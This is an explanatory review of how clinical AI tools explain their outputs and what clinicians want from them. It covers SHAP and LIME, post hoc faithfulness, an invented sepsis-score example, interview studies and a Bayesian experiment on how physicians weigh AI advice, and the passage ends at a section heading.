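# Clinicians, patients and medical AI: what needs to be explained, and to whom

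## What does it mean to explain a clinical tool's output?

Clinical decision support tools are computer programs that give a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as a probability, a warning, a diagnosis or a suggested treatment. Researchers have built them since the 1970s. Early ones such as MYCIN, which advised on bacterial infections, applied rules written by experts, and anyone who could read the rules could trace the advice to its source. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability of Clinical Decision Support Systems Based on Artificial Intelligence*, contrast these knowledge-based tools with data-based ones, which developers train on the records of past patients. Training produces a model, a mathematical function that turns a patient's data into an output and may contain millions of adjustable numbers. A tool is called opaque, or a black box, if its user cannot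 follow how it gets from input to output. Doctors, computer scientists and ethicists still disagree about how much of that process a clinician needs to see before acting, and how much a patient needs to hear about it before agreeing to treatment.

The tools differ in what they show the user. A risk score is a single number, such as the chance that a patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An alert is a message that appears when a score crosses a threshold. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool for emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen that analysed the speech of caller and dispatcher and displayed a warning if the conversation pointed to cardiac arrest. Image readers attach a label to a scan or photograph. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues, 2022) mentions one that separated melanoma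 from harmless moles very well, provided the photographs were good. Treatment recommenders propose a drug, a dose or a next step. Language models, which are programs trained on very large bodies of text, answer typed questions in ordinary sentences.

In all these cases the tool supplies information and people decide. Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, include this division of labour in their definition of decision support. The clinician considers the output alongside the patient's history and examination, then accepts or rejects it. The patient is affected by the result but usually sees neither the screen nor the model, so has to learn about the tool's reasons from the clinician.

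Explaining a tool's output starts with what the output means, before why the tool gave it. Pierce and colleagues use the example of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. They cite a 2021 review that found 44 definitions of the condition among the models that predict it. Most of the models claimed to follow one international definition, but most versions of it left out urine output, its most powerful prognostic sign. "Patient weight" could also mean a measured, estimated or ideal weight. A doctor who reads "high risk of acute kidney injury" on such a tool does not know which definition of the condition it refers to, and an explanation of the model's inner workings would not resolve this.

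### The model in general and the single result

*Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) defines explainability as the characteristic of an AI system that lets people reconstruct why it made a given prediction. Other writers define the word differently, or use "interpretability" or "transparency" for the same idea. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues cite a review of 85 papers that tried to define the notion and found no agreement on what an explanation is. Writers agree more on the distinction between global and local explanations. A global explanation covers the model as a whole, for instance by ranking the inputs that matter most across all patients, while a local explanation covers one output for one patient.

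In their 2020 paper, Amann and colleagues use laboratory tests to illustrate the difference between explaining how a tool works in general and explaining a single result. Clinicians know which biochemical reactions a blood test relies on, so nobody regards the test as a black box, but they cannot explain why the analyser reported a lactate of 4.0 for a particular sample. An AI tool may offer both a general ranking of its inputs and a list of the inputs that drove a particular prediction. Clinicians can use that list to check the prediction for signs of error, such as a combination of values unlike anything in the training data. Amann and colleagues accept that the general explanation may be enough for some uses.

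An AI tool can therefore offer a better explanation of an individual result than an established instrument does, but a weaker explanation of how it works in general. Clinicians understand the chemistry behind a lactate test, and that chemistry is the same in every hospital. A ranking of a model's inputs doesn't explain the mechanism behind its output, and the model may behave differently on new equipment or other patients.

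Explanations also differ in where they come from. An interpretable model is simple enough for its intended user to follow directly, such as a short points score, a small decision tree or a regression with a handful of terms. The model serves as its own explanation only while it stays small, because a regression with hundreds of inputs is hardly readable. To explain an opaque model, someone has to run a second procedure, which usually approximates the model with a simpler one. The result is called a post hoc explanation.

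A plausible explanation of a model's output may not be faithful to what the model computed. The computer scientist Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that every post hoc explanation is an approximation that must be unfaithful somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere would make the original model unnecessary. If the explanations agree with the model in 90% of cases, a tenth of them are wrong, and the user can't tell which. An explanation can also match the model's predictions but misrepresent how the model made them. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in her data, so a second model could reproduce the predictions fairly well from race and attribute them to a factor the first model never used.

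An explanation can be faithful to the model and still mislead a doctor about the patient. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues recount the case of a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave lower risks to people with asthma. The pattern was real in the model's data, where patients with lung disease more often went straight to intensive care, received aggressive treatment and so died less often. A faithful explanation would have listed asthma as a factor that lowers the risk, and a doctor who took this for a medical fact might have sent home the patients who most needed hospital care.

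### What appears on the screen

Tools that work from the patient's record usually display a feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the output. It typically looks like a column of bars, one for each input, coloured by whether the input raised or lowered the risk. SHAP and LIME are the methods behind most of these displays. SHAP, which draws on cooperative game theory, starts from a base value, commonly the average prediction, and divides the difference between that value and the patient's prediction among the inputs. LIME fits a small, readable model to the opaque model's behaviour on cases close to one patient's and reports the small model's weights. *Web-based machine learning application for interpretable prediction of prolonged length of stay* describes a web tool that predicts long hospital stays after spinal surgery and uses both methods.

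For images, the counterpart is a saliency map, a layer of colour over the regions that most influenced the output. It can expose a gross fault. Rudin mentions a neural network that had picked up on the word "portable" in x-ray images, which identifies the type of machine and has no bearing on the patient's lungs. Colour over the word would reveal the problem. But a map shows only which regions influenced the output, not how the network used them. In one of Rudin's illustrations, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", computed on the same photograph of a dog, look nearly identical. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, think the problem is mainly the type of data. A single pixel means nothing, so a doctor who sees a highlighted kidney cannot know whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place.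 If the display names body mass index and glucose, the doctor can at least ask whether those are sensible grounds for the output.

A counterfactual explanation says what would have had to differ for the output to change. Rudin gives the example of a loan applicant who would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt. Such explanations are easy to grasp because people often explain things to one another by contrast, although Amann and colleagues (2022) note that finding useful ones can take a great deal of computation. Other tools show similar past cases. For a new photograph of a mole, a tool might show the three earlier photographs that the model places closest to it, each with its biopsy result. Doctors are used to reasoning from past cases, but they have to work out for themselves how the cases are alike.

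### A sepsis score worked through

An invented example shows how the pieces fit together. A hospital has a sepsis score with four inputs: blood lactate (in mmol/L), breathing rate (breaths per minute), systolic blood pressure (mmHg) and age. The score is a logistic regression, which means that it adds up contributions on the scale of log-odds. If p is the probability of sepsis, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds, L, are the natural logarithm of that ratio. The formula is:

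L = −3.0 + 0.5 × (lactate − 1) + 0.1 × (breathing rate − 16) + 0.02 × (120 − systolic pressure) + 0.02 × (age − 60)

A woman of 70 arrives with a lactate of 4.0, a breathing rate of 24 and a systolic pressure of 95.

| Input | Reference value | This patient | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 1 | 4.0 | +1.5 |
| Breathing rate | 16 | 24 | +0.8 |
| Systolic pressure | 120 | 95 | +0.5 |
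| Age | 60 | 70 | +0.2 |
| Sum | | | +3.0 |

A patient with all four inputs at their reference values has log-odds of −3.0, which the formula p = 1/(1 + e^−L) converts to a 4.7% probability of sepsis. The contributions for the patient in the table add 3.0, so her log-odds are 0 and her probability is 50%. The last column of the table is a faithful feature attribution because it lists the numbers that the model added up. The model's formula is the global explanation. Each further mmol/L of lactate multiplies the odds by e^0.5, or about 1.65, for every patient. *Role of artificial intelligence in ICU therapeutic decision-making for severe infections* distinguishes interpretable from opaque models at this step, because the internal calculations of many neural networks yield no such figure.

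Unlike contributions on the log-odds scale, contributions in percentage points depend on the order in which the inputs are added. Lactate alone takes the reference patient from 4.7% to 18%. The other three inputs together add the same 1.5 to the log-odds, yet they take her from 18% to 50%. A screen that shows "13 percentage points" for lactate is therefore right only if lactate is added first. SHAP averages over all possible orders, so no single order has to be chosen. The formula also stops being easy to read once it contains interactions, as *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score* points out. If the effect of lactate depended on blood pressure, lactate would no longer have a single weight.

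Suppose the tool issues an alert when a patient's risk reaches 30%. One counterfactual for this patient is that, with a lactate of 2.3 instead of 4.0, her risk would have been just under 30% and no alert would have appeared. A normal breathing rate would not have prevented the alert, because her risk would still have been 31%. Neither statement is advice on treatment. Lowering the lactate reading would not treat the infection behind it, and Amann and colleagues (2022) warn that clinicians may mistake such correlations for causes.

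Doctors already use hundreds of hand-made scores that work on the same principle, with whole-number points instead of decimals. Rudin gives a computer-generated score for the risk of rearrest that anyone can work out with a pencil. Each point adds 1 to the log-odds, so a total of 0 means a risk of 26.9%, 1 means 50% and 2 means 73.1%.

### Must accuracy suffer?

If a formula of this size predicted as well as a large neural network, hospitals would have little use for post hoc explanations, but the common view is that it does not. Xu and colleagues write that transparent models tend to perform worse on large, complex datasets, and Amann and colleagues (2020) call the trade-off between performance and explainability a big challenge for developers. Rudin calls it a myth that there must be such a trade-off. It is often illustrated with a falling curve. Rudin's example, from a funding call by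 the US defence research agency DARPA, has no data behind it and no units on its axes. A similar curve appears in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), though the text describes it as tentative.

Rudin's claim concerns structured data with meaningful inputs, such as ages and laboratory values in a table. In her work predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could understand the results, they were able to correct the data, which improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did. In criminal justice, she compares COMPAS, a proprietary score with more than 130 inputs, with three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences, and reports similar accuracy.

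Later tests on tabular data mostly support her view. *Challenging the Performance-interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of additive model, which sum a separate curve for each input, with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 benchmark datasets. It found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. However, a developer may have to try several interpretable methods. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared such methods on 79 yes-or-no prediction tasks and found no stable ranking.

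Regression and machine learning perform more similarly in clinical studies. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to one who does not; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For predicting which stroke patients will not benefit from having an artery reopened, *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* reports a mean AUC of 0.83 for regression and 0.81 for machine learning, with a much wider spread for machine learning. For predicting leaks after stomach surgery, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* reports an AUC of 0.846 for machine learning, based on two studies, and 0.775 for regression, based on four, but the difference was not statistically significant.

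An accurate tool should rank patients correctly, and the risks it gives should also be calibrated, meaning that about 20% of patients given a risk of 20% should turn out to have the condition. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) compared the calibration of a form of logistic regression with that of three large networks pretrained on artificial tables, using simulated patients whose true risks were known. The strongest evidence for the networks came from 1,000 randomly drawn designs, where their calibration error was clearly lower than regression's in 25% to 38% and clearly higher in none. In the 48 main scenarios, the best-known network, TabPFN-3.5, did better than regression in only four, all with 200 patients and a rare outcome, and counted as equivalent in the rest. The margins for equivalence were wide, so the study could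 have missed small advantages.

For images, Rudin grants that deep learning brought major gains and claims only that some interpretability can be built into such models without loss of accuracy. According to *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability does appear when the function to learn is complex and the data are rich enough to support a complex model, which describes scans much better than four vital signs. Cinà and colleagues would decide case by case. Rudin proposes that anyone who introduces an opaque model for high-stakes decisions should have to report how accurate an interpretable one is on the same task. This would make case-by-case decisions easier, and it seems a modest requirement for scores built on tabular data.

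### Right and wrong advice, followed and rejected

Even an accurate tool will sometimes give wrong advice, and the clinician has to decide whether to follow the advice without knowing if it is right. The clinician may therefore follow right advice, reject right advice, follow wrong advice or reject wrong advice.

| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
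| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Over-reliance often stems from automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. If an explanation simply makes clinicians agree with the tool more often, it reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance. A useful explanation must make them more likely to follow correct advice and less likely to follow incorrect advice, and whether explanations do this has to be tested by experiment.

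Three figures describe an alert's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition who trigger an alert. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition who don't. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, and it depends heavily on how common the condition is. If a tool with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% is used on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis, it raises 40 true alerts and misses 10 patients. It also raises 95 false alerts among the other 950, so the positive predictive value is 40 out of 135, or about 30%. If only 10 of the 1,000 had sepsis, the same tool would raise 8 true alerts and 99 false ones, and the positive predictive value would drop to about 7%.

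The Copenhagen dispatchers worked under conditions like the second case, since cardiac arrests made up less than 1% of emergency calls. Without the tool, they recognised about 75% of these arrests. The tool recognised a larger share, and did so faster. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers with the tool did not recognise significantly more arrests than those without it, because they rarely acted adequately on its alerts. Amann and colleagues suspect a lack of trust, and suggest the large number of false alarms as one reason. Another may be that the alert did not show which part of the conversation had triggered it or how confident the model was, so the dispatchers had little information to help them tell true alarms from false ones.

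## What do clinicians want a tool to tell them?

Unlike the Copenhagen dispatchers, who could not ask why their tool had raised an alarm, users of MYCIN, the 1970s program for bacterial infections, could ask for its reasoning. MYCIN used several hundred if-then rules. It started from a goal, such as identifying the organism behind an infection, looked for rules that could establish it, and then looked for the facts those rules required. If a fact was missing, it asked the doctor. Instead of answering, the doctor could type WHY, and MYCIN would display the rule it was working on, with the conditions it had already established and the one the answer would settle. Typing WHY again brought up the higher goal that the rule served. Typing HOW traced a conclusion back to the rules and facts behind it.

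One MYCIN rule said that if a bloodstream infection was found in a sample from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria had probably entered through the gut, there was suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.7, that the organism was *Bacteroides*. A doctor could read this and disagree with it. MYCIN's answers were also faithful, because the program displayed the same rules that it ran. But the answers did not include the reasons behind the rules. Clancey's *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983) gave the example of a rule against prescribing tetracycline to young children. The drug stains growing teeth, but the rule did not mention teeth, so asking WHY repeatedly could not produce the medical reason.

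In *An Analysis of Physician Attitudes Regarding Computer-Based Clinical Consultation Systems* (1981), Teach and MYCIN's developer, Shortliffe, asked physicians to rate possible requirements for these systems. The physicians rated the ability to explain diagnostic and treatment decisions highest, well above never making a mistake. This order makes sense for anyone used to human consultants, who also make mistakes, because a doctor who hears a consultant's reasons has a chance of catching the error.

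Two studies from 2019 examined what clinicians want from tools that learn from data. Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed clinicians in intensive care and emergency medicine. The clinicians saw explanations largely as a way to justify their decisions to colleagues and patients. They wanted to know which factors lay behind a prediction, so that they could compare these with their own judgement. They also wanted to know how certain the model was and where it was likely to fail. Cai, Winter and colleagues, in *"Hello AI"*, studied 21 pathologists before, during and after they used a neural network that graded prostate cancer. The pathologists asked about the model as a whole, including its known strengths and weaknesses, what its developers had designed it to do, and whether it tended to grade strictly or leniently, as they might ask about a new colleague.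 Much of this is global explanation, which a saliency map on one slide would not supply.

### Accuracy before reasons

More recent interviews suggest a different order of priorities from the one in 1981. For *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* (2025), Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues interviewed 23 UK doctors who regularly read electrocardiograms (ECGs), the tracings of the heart's electrical activity. ECG machines have long printed automatic interpretations, and most of the doctors distrusted them. Several had learned early in their careers to ignore the printout. One junior doctor recalled being terrified when the machine reported a major heart attack that the doctor could not find on the tracing. The doctors were much more hopeful about future AI tools. Most said they would not need to understand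 how such a tool reached its answer if high accuracy was guaranteed.

No tool comes with that guarantee, so the answer does not show what the same doctors would want from one that is right most of the time. The study also defined explainability very strictly, as the ability to comprehend every step by which an algorithm produces its output. Doctors do not ask this of a laboratory analyser either. They did like a display that coloured the tracing according to the length of the QT interval, the time the heart's main chambers take to contract and recover, because it showed them where to look. One doctor thought that a highlighted stretch "automatically adds weight to whatever conclusion it draws", which would include a wrong conclusion.

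Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) examined the relation between accuracy and explanation more closely in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. They interviewed 14 doctors and nurses from Australian intensive care units about a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, that a patient's vital signs will trigger the hospital's early warning score. For each of two patients, the participants saw the three main factors behind the alert, first according to one post hoc method and then another. The methods disagreed, and for the first patient, one ranked the vital sign that triggered the alarm first while the other left it out.

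This did not bother the participants much, as long as the alert was right. Six of them trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A senior nurse would have taken a warning seriously even with a poor explanation, since it was up to the staff to find out what was wrong with the patient. Staff can respond to such an alert by examining the patient instead of relying on the explanation. They have no such immediate way to check a recommended drug, and one senior doctor would have trusted a tool to list the patients to see first but not to choose drugs or doses.

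Another reason the participants tolerated bad explanations may be that the researchers had chosen cases in which the model was right. On a ward, nobody knows in advance whether an alert is right, and an odd explanation may be the first hint that it's wrong.

### When tool and clinician disagree

Clinicians want reasons for some outputs more than for others. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 16 staff at an HIV clinic in South Carolina, including physicians, nurse practitioners, pharmacists and social workers. The staff tried a prototype that displayed a patient's risk of viral failure, which means that treatment no longer keeps the virus suppressed. A separate view, made with LIME, listed the factors behind the risk. One clinician would open that view only if the tool's estimate differed from their own, for instance if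 the tool gave a high risk for a patient they thought was at moderate or low risk.

Wu and colleagues treat this as a general pattern but quote only that one clinician to support it. Other studies make it more credible. The clinicians Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed in 2019 also cared most about the factors behind a prediction when it conflicted with their own view. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (*Prescribing a dose of transparency*, 2026) showed 15 German heart specialists, nurses and other staff a prototype that warned of decompensation, a sudden worsening of heart failure. One cardiologist wanted additional explanations if the first was not immediately convincing. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, 2025) watched five psychologists in Denmark use a model that suggested which of four treatments an applicant to an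 online clinic should receive. One expected to look only at the main chart in everyday work and to click further if the result was not clear-cut.

This habit is efficient, and it directs attention to cases where there must be a mistake. One of the four fictional patients the Danish researchers created for the sessions was hard to assess because the questionnaire totals were all low. The model proposed treatment for a specific phobia, and its explanation pointed mainly to one answer, in which the patient had reported a phobia. This surprised several of the psychologists, who had overlooked that answer. The explanation was useful here because it pointed them to a fact in the record that they could check themselves.

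Clinicians who open the explanation only when they disagree with the tool are not protected when both make the same mistake, because they won't see any sign of the error in the explanation. One of the Danish psychologists said that agreement with the model had increased their trust in it, "but who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well". Opening the explanation after a disagreement is also risky, since a persuasive but wrong explanation could lead a clinician to abandon a correct judgement. Only experiments can show how often either problem occurs.

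### Experience, time and the difficulty of the task

Rahman and colleagues conclude that junior staff need explanations more than senior staff do, and that everyone needs them less as a tool becomes familiar. But only two of the 14 participants mentioned a link between experience and the need for explanations. The researchers also interviewed each person only once, about a tool that nobody had used on a ward, so they could not observe whether interest in explanations declined with use. The idea is still plausible, because a nurse who has seen a hundred correct alerts has evidence about the tool that a list of factors doesn't provide.

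Junior staff may also be the least able to notice a bad explanation. In the ECG study, Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues found that doctors with less training worried about their own reading when it conflicted with the machine's, because they did not feel experienced enough to ignore the machine. These doctors also wanted displays that helped them learn. But if a junior doctor learns from an explanation that is wrong, they may repeat its errors in later cases.

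Six of the Australian participants thought the need for an explanation depended on the complexity of the patient's condition or of the decision. A nurse contrasted assigning a bed with diagnosing a pneumonia that could be mistaken for chronic lung disease. A bed assignment hardly needs a reason, and staff can easily reverse it. For the diagnosis, the reasons are most of what a clinician needs to tell the two conditions apart.

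Clinicians who are short of time want less explanation, even when the stakes are high. One emergency doctor told Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues, "In clinical practice, I actually want to know less", because the staff were already overwhelmed. Haas and colleagues tested three explanations of one prediction on busy people: a SHAP bar chart, a table of counterfactuals, and an "anchor", a rule giving conditions under which the model makes the same prediction. Twelve of the 15 participants ranked the bar chart first. They could take it in at a glance, whereas seven found the table time-consuming. The anchor was quick to read, but it mentioned only two blood values, and ten people ranked it last. Several complained that they already knew the information in it.

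People can like a chart because it confirms what they already believe, so the bar chart's popularity is not evidence of its quality. Ten participants said it agreed with their own clinical experience, and one cardiologist liked seeing NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, at the top because they would have guessed that. Some participants also did not know what a SHAP value was until the interviewers explained it.

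Eight of the 15 wanted a combination of formats. One proposed showing the bar chart by default, with the counterfactuals a click away. The Australian participants wanted something similar, and half asked for short, optional explanations. A layered display like this suits people with different amounts of experience and time. But it also relies on clinicians to decide when to look more closely, and they may not recognise the cases that call for it.

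### Something to act on

Several of the HIV clinicians had little use for a risk score by itself, because they could already judge a patient's risk from the viral load, the amount of virus in the blood. "I need something to intervene on", one of them told Wu and colleagues. This clinician imagined a screen that broke down a 67% risk of failure into 20 points for drug use, 15 for missed doses and 15 for homelessness. The clinic could then ask a social worker to look for housing. Another clinician would deal with transport first if the lack of it accounted for half of a patient's risk.

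These are reasonable things to want, but a feature attribution cannot provide them. LIME's weights describe how the model behaves, not how much a patient's risk would fall if they were housed. Researchers have to study the effect of housing on people with HIV separately. A clinician who reads "15 points" as the expected benefit of housing is mistaking a correlation for a cause, an error Amann and colleagues warn about.

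The model may also lack data on the factors that matter most. The HIV clinicians regarded housing, money and family support as central to whether patients kept taking their medicine, but medical records often leave them out. An attribution can only divide the risk among the model's inputs. If homelessness leads to missed appointments and the model has data only on the appointments, the attribution will assign the risk to the missed appointments.

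Counterfactual explanations look closer to what clinicians ask for, because they show a change that would lower the predicted risk. In the German study, six participants thought the explanations could help in choosing a treatment, but one doctor objected that nobody can directly influence NT-proBNP. A cardiologist feared that a scenario with higher haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, might prompt a colleague to order an unnecessary transfusion. The same cardiologist considered the sodium level in another scenario incompatible with life. Six participants at first misread the table's rows as successive measurements, although each row described a separate hypothetical case. Developers could restrict the scenarios to changes that a treatment can safely produce, but they could not identify those changes from the model alone.

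Some requests were simpler to meet and did not require an explanation of the model's inner workings. A German cardiologist learned little from a risk of 83%, but would have called the patient immediately if told that the risk had risen tenfold. Most of the Australian participants also asked for information they could act on, such as trends in vital signs, instead of routine figures such as the length of the hospital stay. At the HIV clinic, the prototype's timeline numbered the visits instead of dating them, and one clinician wanted to know when an entry about injection drug use was recorded. Like the 44 definitions of kidney injury that Pierce and colleagues mention, these requests concern what the numbers on the screen refer to.

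### Patients like theirs

Before they consider an individual result, many clinicians want to know whether the tool suits their patient. In *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts who develop AI for healthcare or help to introduce it. The clinicians wanted to compare their own patient with the patients in the training data, so they needed to know where the data came from, how many patients it covered, and whom the developers had included or excluded.

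Mingels and colleagues cite an example of what can happen without such information. INFLUENCE, a Dutch tool, estimates the risk that breast cancer will return in people who have completed treatment intended to cure them. Others used it for decisions about a patient's first treatment, which its developers had not designed it for, and it led to inadequate recommendations. A plain statement of which patients the tool is for might have prevented this, though a list of the factors behind each prediction probably would not have.

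The clinicians also found the AUC hard to use. It describes how well a model ranks patients, but a doctor who receives an alert wants to know how likely it is to be true and whether the tool is reliable enough for the decision they face. Even a published figure for correct alerts can differ greatly from what a doctor would see in practice. Haas and colleagues report that 84% of their heart failure prototype's positive predictions were correct, but 95 of the 173 observations in their data came from decompensated patients. Among people monitored at home, far fewer would be about to decompensate at any given moment, so the positive predictive value would be much lower. Haas and colleagues describe the model as unfit for clinical use.

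In the interviews, Mingels and colleagues showed participants three ways of documenting the same model. A Model Card is a one- or two-page summary that developers write mainly for other developers. Model Facts is a similar summary for clinicians, inspired by the boxes that set out a medicine's benefits and risks. TRIPOD-AI is a checklist for scientific articles about prediction models. The participants found something useful in each but thought none was sufficient. The clinicians found the checklist's entry on class imbalance, which describes how unevenly the training data is divided between outcomes, important but too technical, and suggested a table or graph instead. They also wanted specific warnings about misuse, and all the information available inside the software they already used.

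Several of the same researchers analysed the interviews again in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026), focusing on how clinicians and AI experts differed. The clinicians stressed how to use an output and what to do next within their existing routines, while the AI experts concentrated more on technical characteristics and performance metrics. This is a difference of emphasis, since one of the experts had also put the training population first. But it helps explain why developers can write thorough documents that still don't answer a clinician's question.

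The reanalysis also criticises the original study's assumption that clinicians will use a tool appropriately once they have more and better information. The clinicians left much of the responsibility for trusting a tool to their institutions, and they reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with its errors. A clinician who expects the hospital to have checked a tool may never read its information sheet, however good it is.

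The Danish psychologists wanted to know how far they could rely on a particular prediction. The tool they tried ran its model 100 times for each patient, each time with a random 5% of the network switched off, and plotted the spread of the resulting probabilities. They mixed up the terms "confidence" and "uncertainty", but they read the plots correctly. One would have sent a case to the whole team if the shapes for two treatments overlapped too much. The plots could not reflect information the model never received, and all five psychologists saw it as a serious limitation that the model left out what applicants had written in their own words. Those answers might reveal a risk of suicide or show that a clear-looking score was misleading. The psychologists also wanted evidence that the model was valid before anyone used it in practice.

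### Stated wishes

These interviews are good for finding questions that developers had not thought of, but they are much weaker evidence of how common each wish is or what clinicians would do at work.

| Study | Participants | What they responded to |
|---|---|---|
| Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues | 23 UK doctors | Pictures of a possible ECG display |
| Wu and colleagues | 16 staff at one US HIV clinic | Static screens with three hypothetical patients |
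| Haas and colleagues | 15 German heart specialists and other staff | One prediction, explained in three ways |
| Rahman and colleagues | 14 Australian intensive care doctors and nurses | Two patients on a prototype |
| Mingels and colleagues | 8 Dutch clinicians and 8 AI experts | Three sample documents about one model |
| Kelly and colleagues | 5 Danish psychologists | A working model with four invented patients |

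The clinicians who agree to such interviews may differ from their colleagues. Mingels and colleagues invited 26 clinicians, and 18 declined, eight of them for lack of time, so the busiest clinicians, who probably have the least patience for layered information, are likely to be missing. In several studies the researchers also asked about their own work, and participants may have held back criticism to be polite. Kelly had helped to build the Danish model, one of the German interviewers had worked on the heart failure prototype, and the UK doctors commented on a display that the research team had designed.

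The displays affected the answers. Wu and colleagues showed their participants LIME's unformatted output, so their complaints about the explanation may reflect its layout more than how much they wanted reasons. The tool also gave no time frame for its predictions, and nobody can tell how urgently to act on a risk without one.

Above all, clinicians may not behave as they predict. In the Danish study, for example, participants worked with a running model, and one psychologist said they would trust it as a screening aid but not to make a diagnosis. Yet early in the session, the same psychologist adopted the model's prediction when undecided about a patient whose symptoms the researchers had written to fit both depression and social anxiety.

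## How do physicians weigh a tool's advice against their own judgement?

The Danish psychologist who adopted the model's prediction while undecided may have acted reasonably. Advice from a fairly accurate source should move a person torn between two diagnoses further than a person almost certain of one. We can use probability theory to calculate exactly how far, given the strength of the person's own view and the accuracy of the advice. Researchers can then use the result as a benchmark to measure whether physicians give a tool too much weight or too little.

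### The benchmark

Bayes' rule describes how to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 75% corresponds to odds of 3 to 1, or 3:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are a physician's odds that a patient has the condition before seeing a test result, and the posterior odds are what those odds should be afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the result's frequency in people with the condition divided by its frequency in people without it. For a positive result, this equals sensitivity / (1 − specificity), and for a negative result, it equals (1 − sensitivity) / specificity.

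One example is the urine dipstick, a quick test for urinary tract infections. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, cite a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 58% for the version that detects signs of white blood cells. If a physician thinks a patient has a 50% chance of infection, the odds are 1. A positive result multiplies the odds by 0.81/0.42, or 1.93, and raises the probability to about 66%. A negative result multiplies them by 0.19/0.58, or 0.33, and lowers it to about 25%. The negative result changes the estimate more (25 percentage points versus 16), so this dipstick is better at ruling out an infection than at confirming one.

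In their experiment, Huang and colleagues gave physicians rounded values of 80% and 60%. The likelihood ratios are then exactly 2 and 1/3.

| Probability before the result | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 8% |
| 50% | 67% | 25% |
| 80% | 89% | 57% |

The calculation is the same whether the result comes from a paper test strip or a neural network, but it assumes that the physician has not already used the same evidence. If a tool's warning rests on a fever that the physician has already taken into account, multiplying the physician's odds by the tool's full likelihood ratio counts the fever twice.

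### One signal, two names

At the end of 2025, Huang and colleagues used this benchmark in a survey of Danish primary care. They analysed the answers of 372 physicians from 21.5% of the country's primary care clinics. Each physician read six descriptions of women with urinary symptoms, estimated the probability of an infection and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics. Then they saw a test result and answered again.

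The researchers randomly assigned 193 of the physicians to see a dipstick result and 179 to see the output of a hypothetical AI tool. The tool supposedly predicted the later laboratory finding from the patient's medical history and current dipstick test, and the physicians were to assume it had clinical approval. Both groups received the same accuracy figures, and each result was randomly set to positive or negative. By the benchmark, the two groups should have revised their estimates equally.

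The dipstick group changed its estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points, and the AI group by 7.6 points (41%) less. Much of the gap came from physicians who hardly changed their estimates. In the AI group, 34% of physicians moved theirs by less than three points in at least four of the six cases, compared with 7% in the dipstick group.

A low opinion of the stated accuracy does not explain this. Before the experiment, the physicians had guessed that the real dipstick had a sensitivity of about 76% and a specificity of about 50%, so the AI tool's stated figures were slightly better than their estimates for the test they used every day. When the researchers asked what had influenced them, the physicians who ignored the tool were more likely to mention general distrust or a lack of transparency. One wrote, "I don't trust AI yet". Those who used it were more likely to mention its accuracy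 or that it drew on more data than they had.

The physicians who ignored the tool's advice were not noticeably older, less familiar with generative AI or worse at prescribing. They tended to work in clinics that held more phone consultations and used microscopes less. But the researchers checked 25 such characteristics, so some of these links may be due to chance.

Some discounting could have been rational, because the stated accuracy describes how the tool performs across patients in general, whereas Bayes' rule requires its accuracy given what the physician already knows. The case description included part of the medical history that the tool used, so a careful physician might have treated the prediction as partly repeating information they already had. But this overlap was small, because the tool did not use the patient's current symptoms, and the same physicians ignored a much larger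 overlap later in the experiment.

### Two errors in using the tool

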